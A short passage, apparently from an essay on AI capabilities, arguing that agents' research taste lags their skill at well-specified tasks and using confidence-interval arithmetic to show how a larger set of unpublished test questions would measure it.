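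Research taste has probably begun to improve, but from a lower starting point and much more slowly than the ability to carry out well-specified tasks. A larger set of unpublished questions would make this easier to judge. If agents failed on 20 of them in a row, we could be about 95 per cent confident that their success rate was below 14 per cent. With only two failures, the same level of confidence only puts the rate below 78 per cent. If a later generation then succeeded on five of the 20, that would be better evidence of growing research taste than any increase in the length of the tasks that agents can complete and a computer can check.
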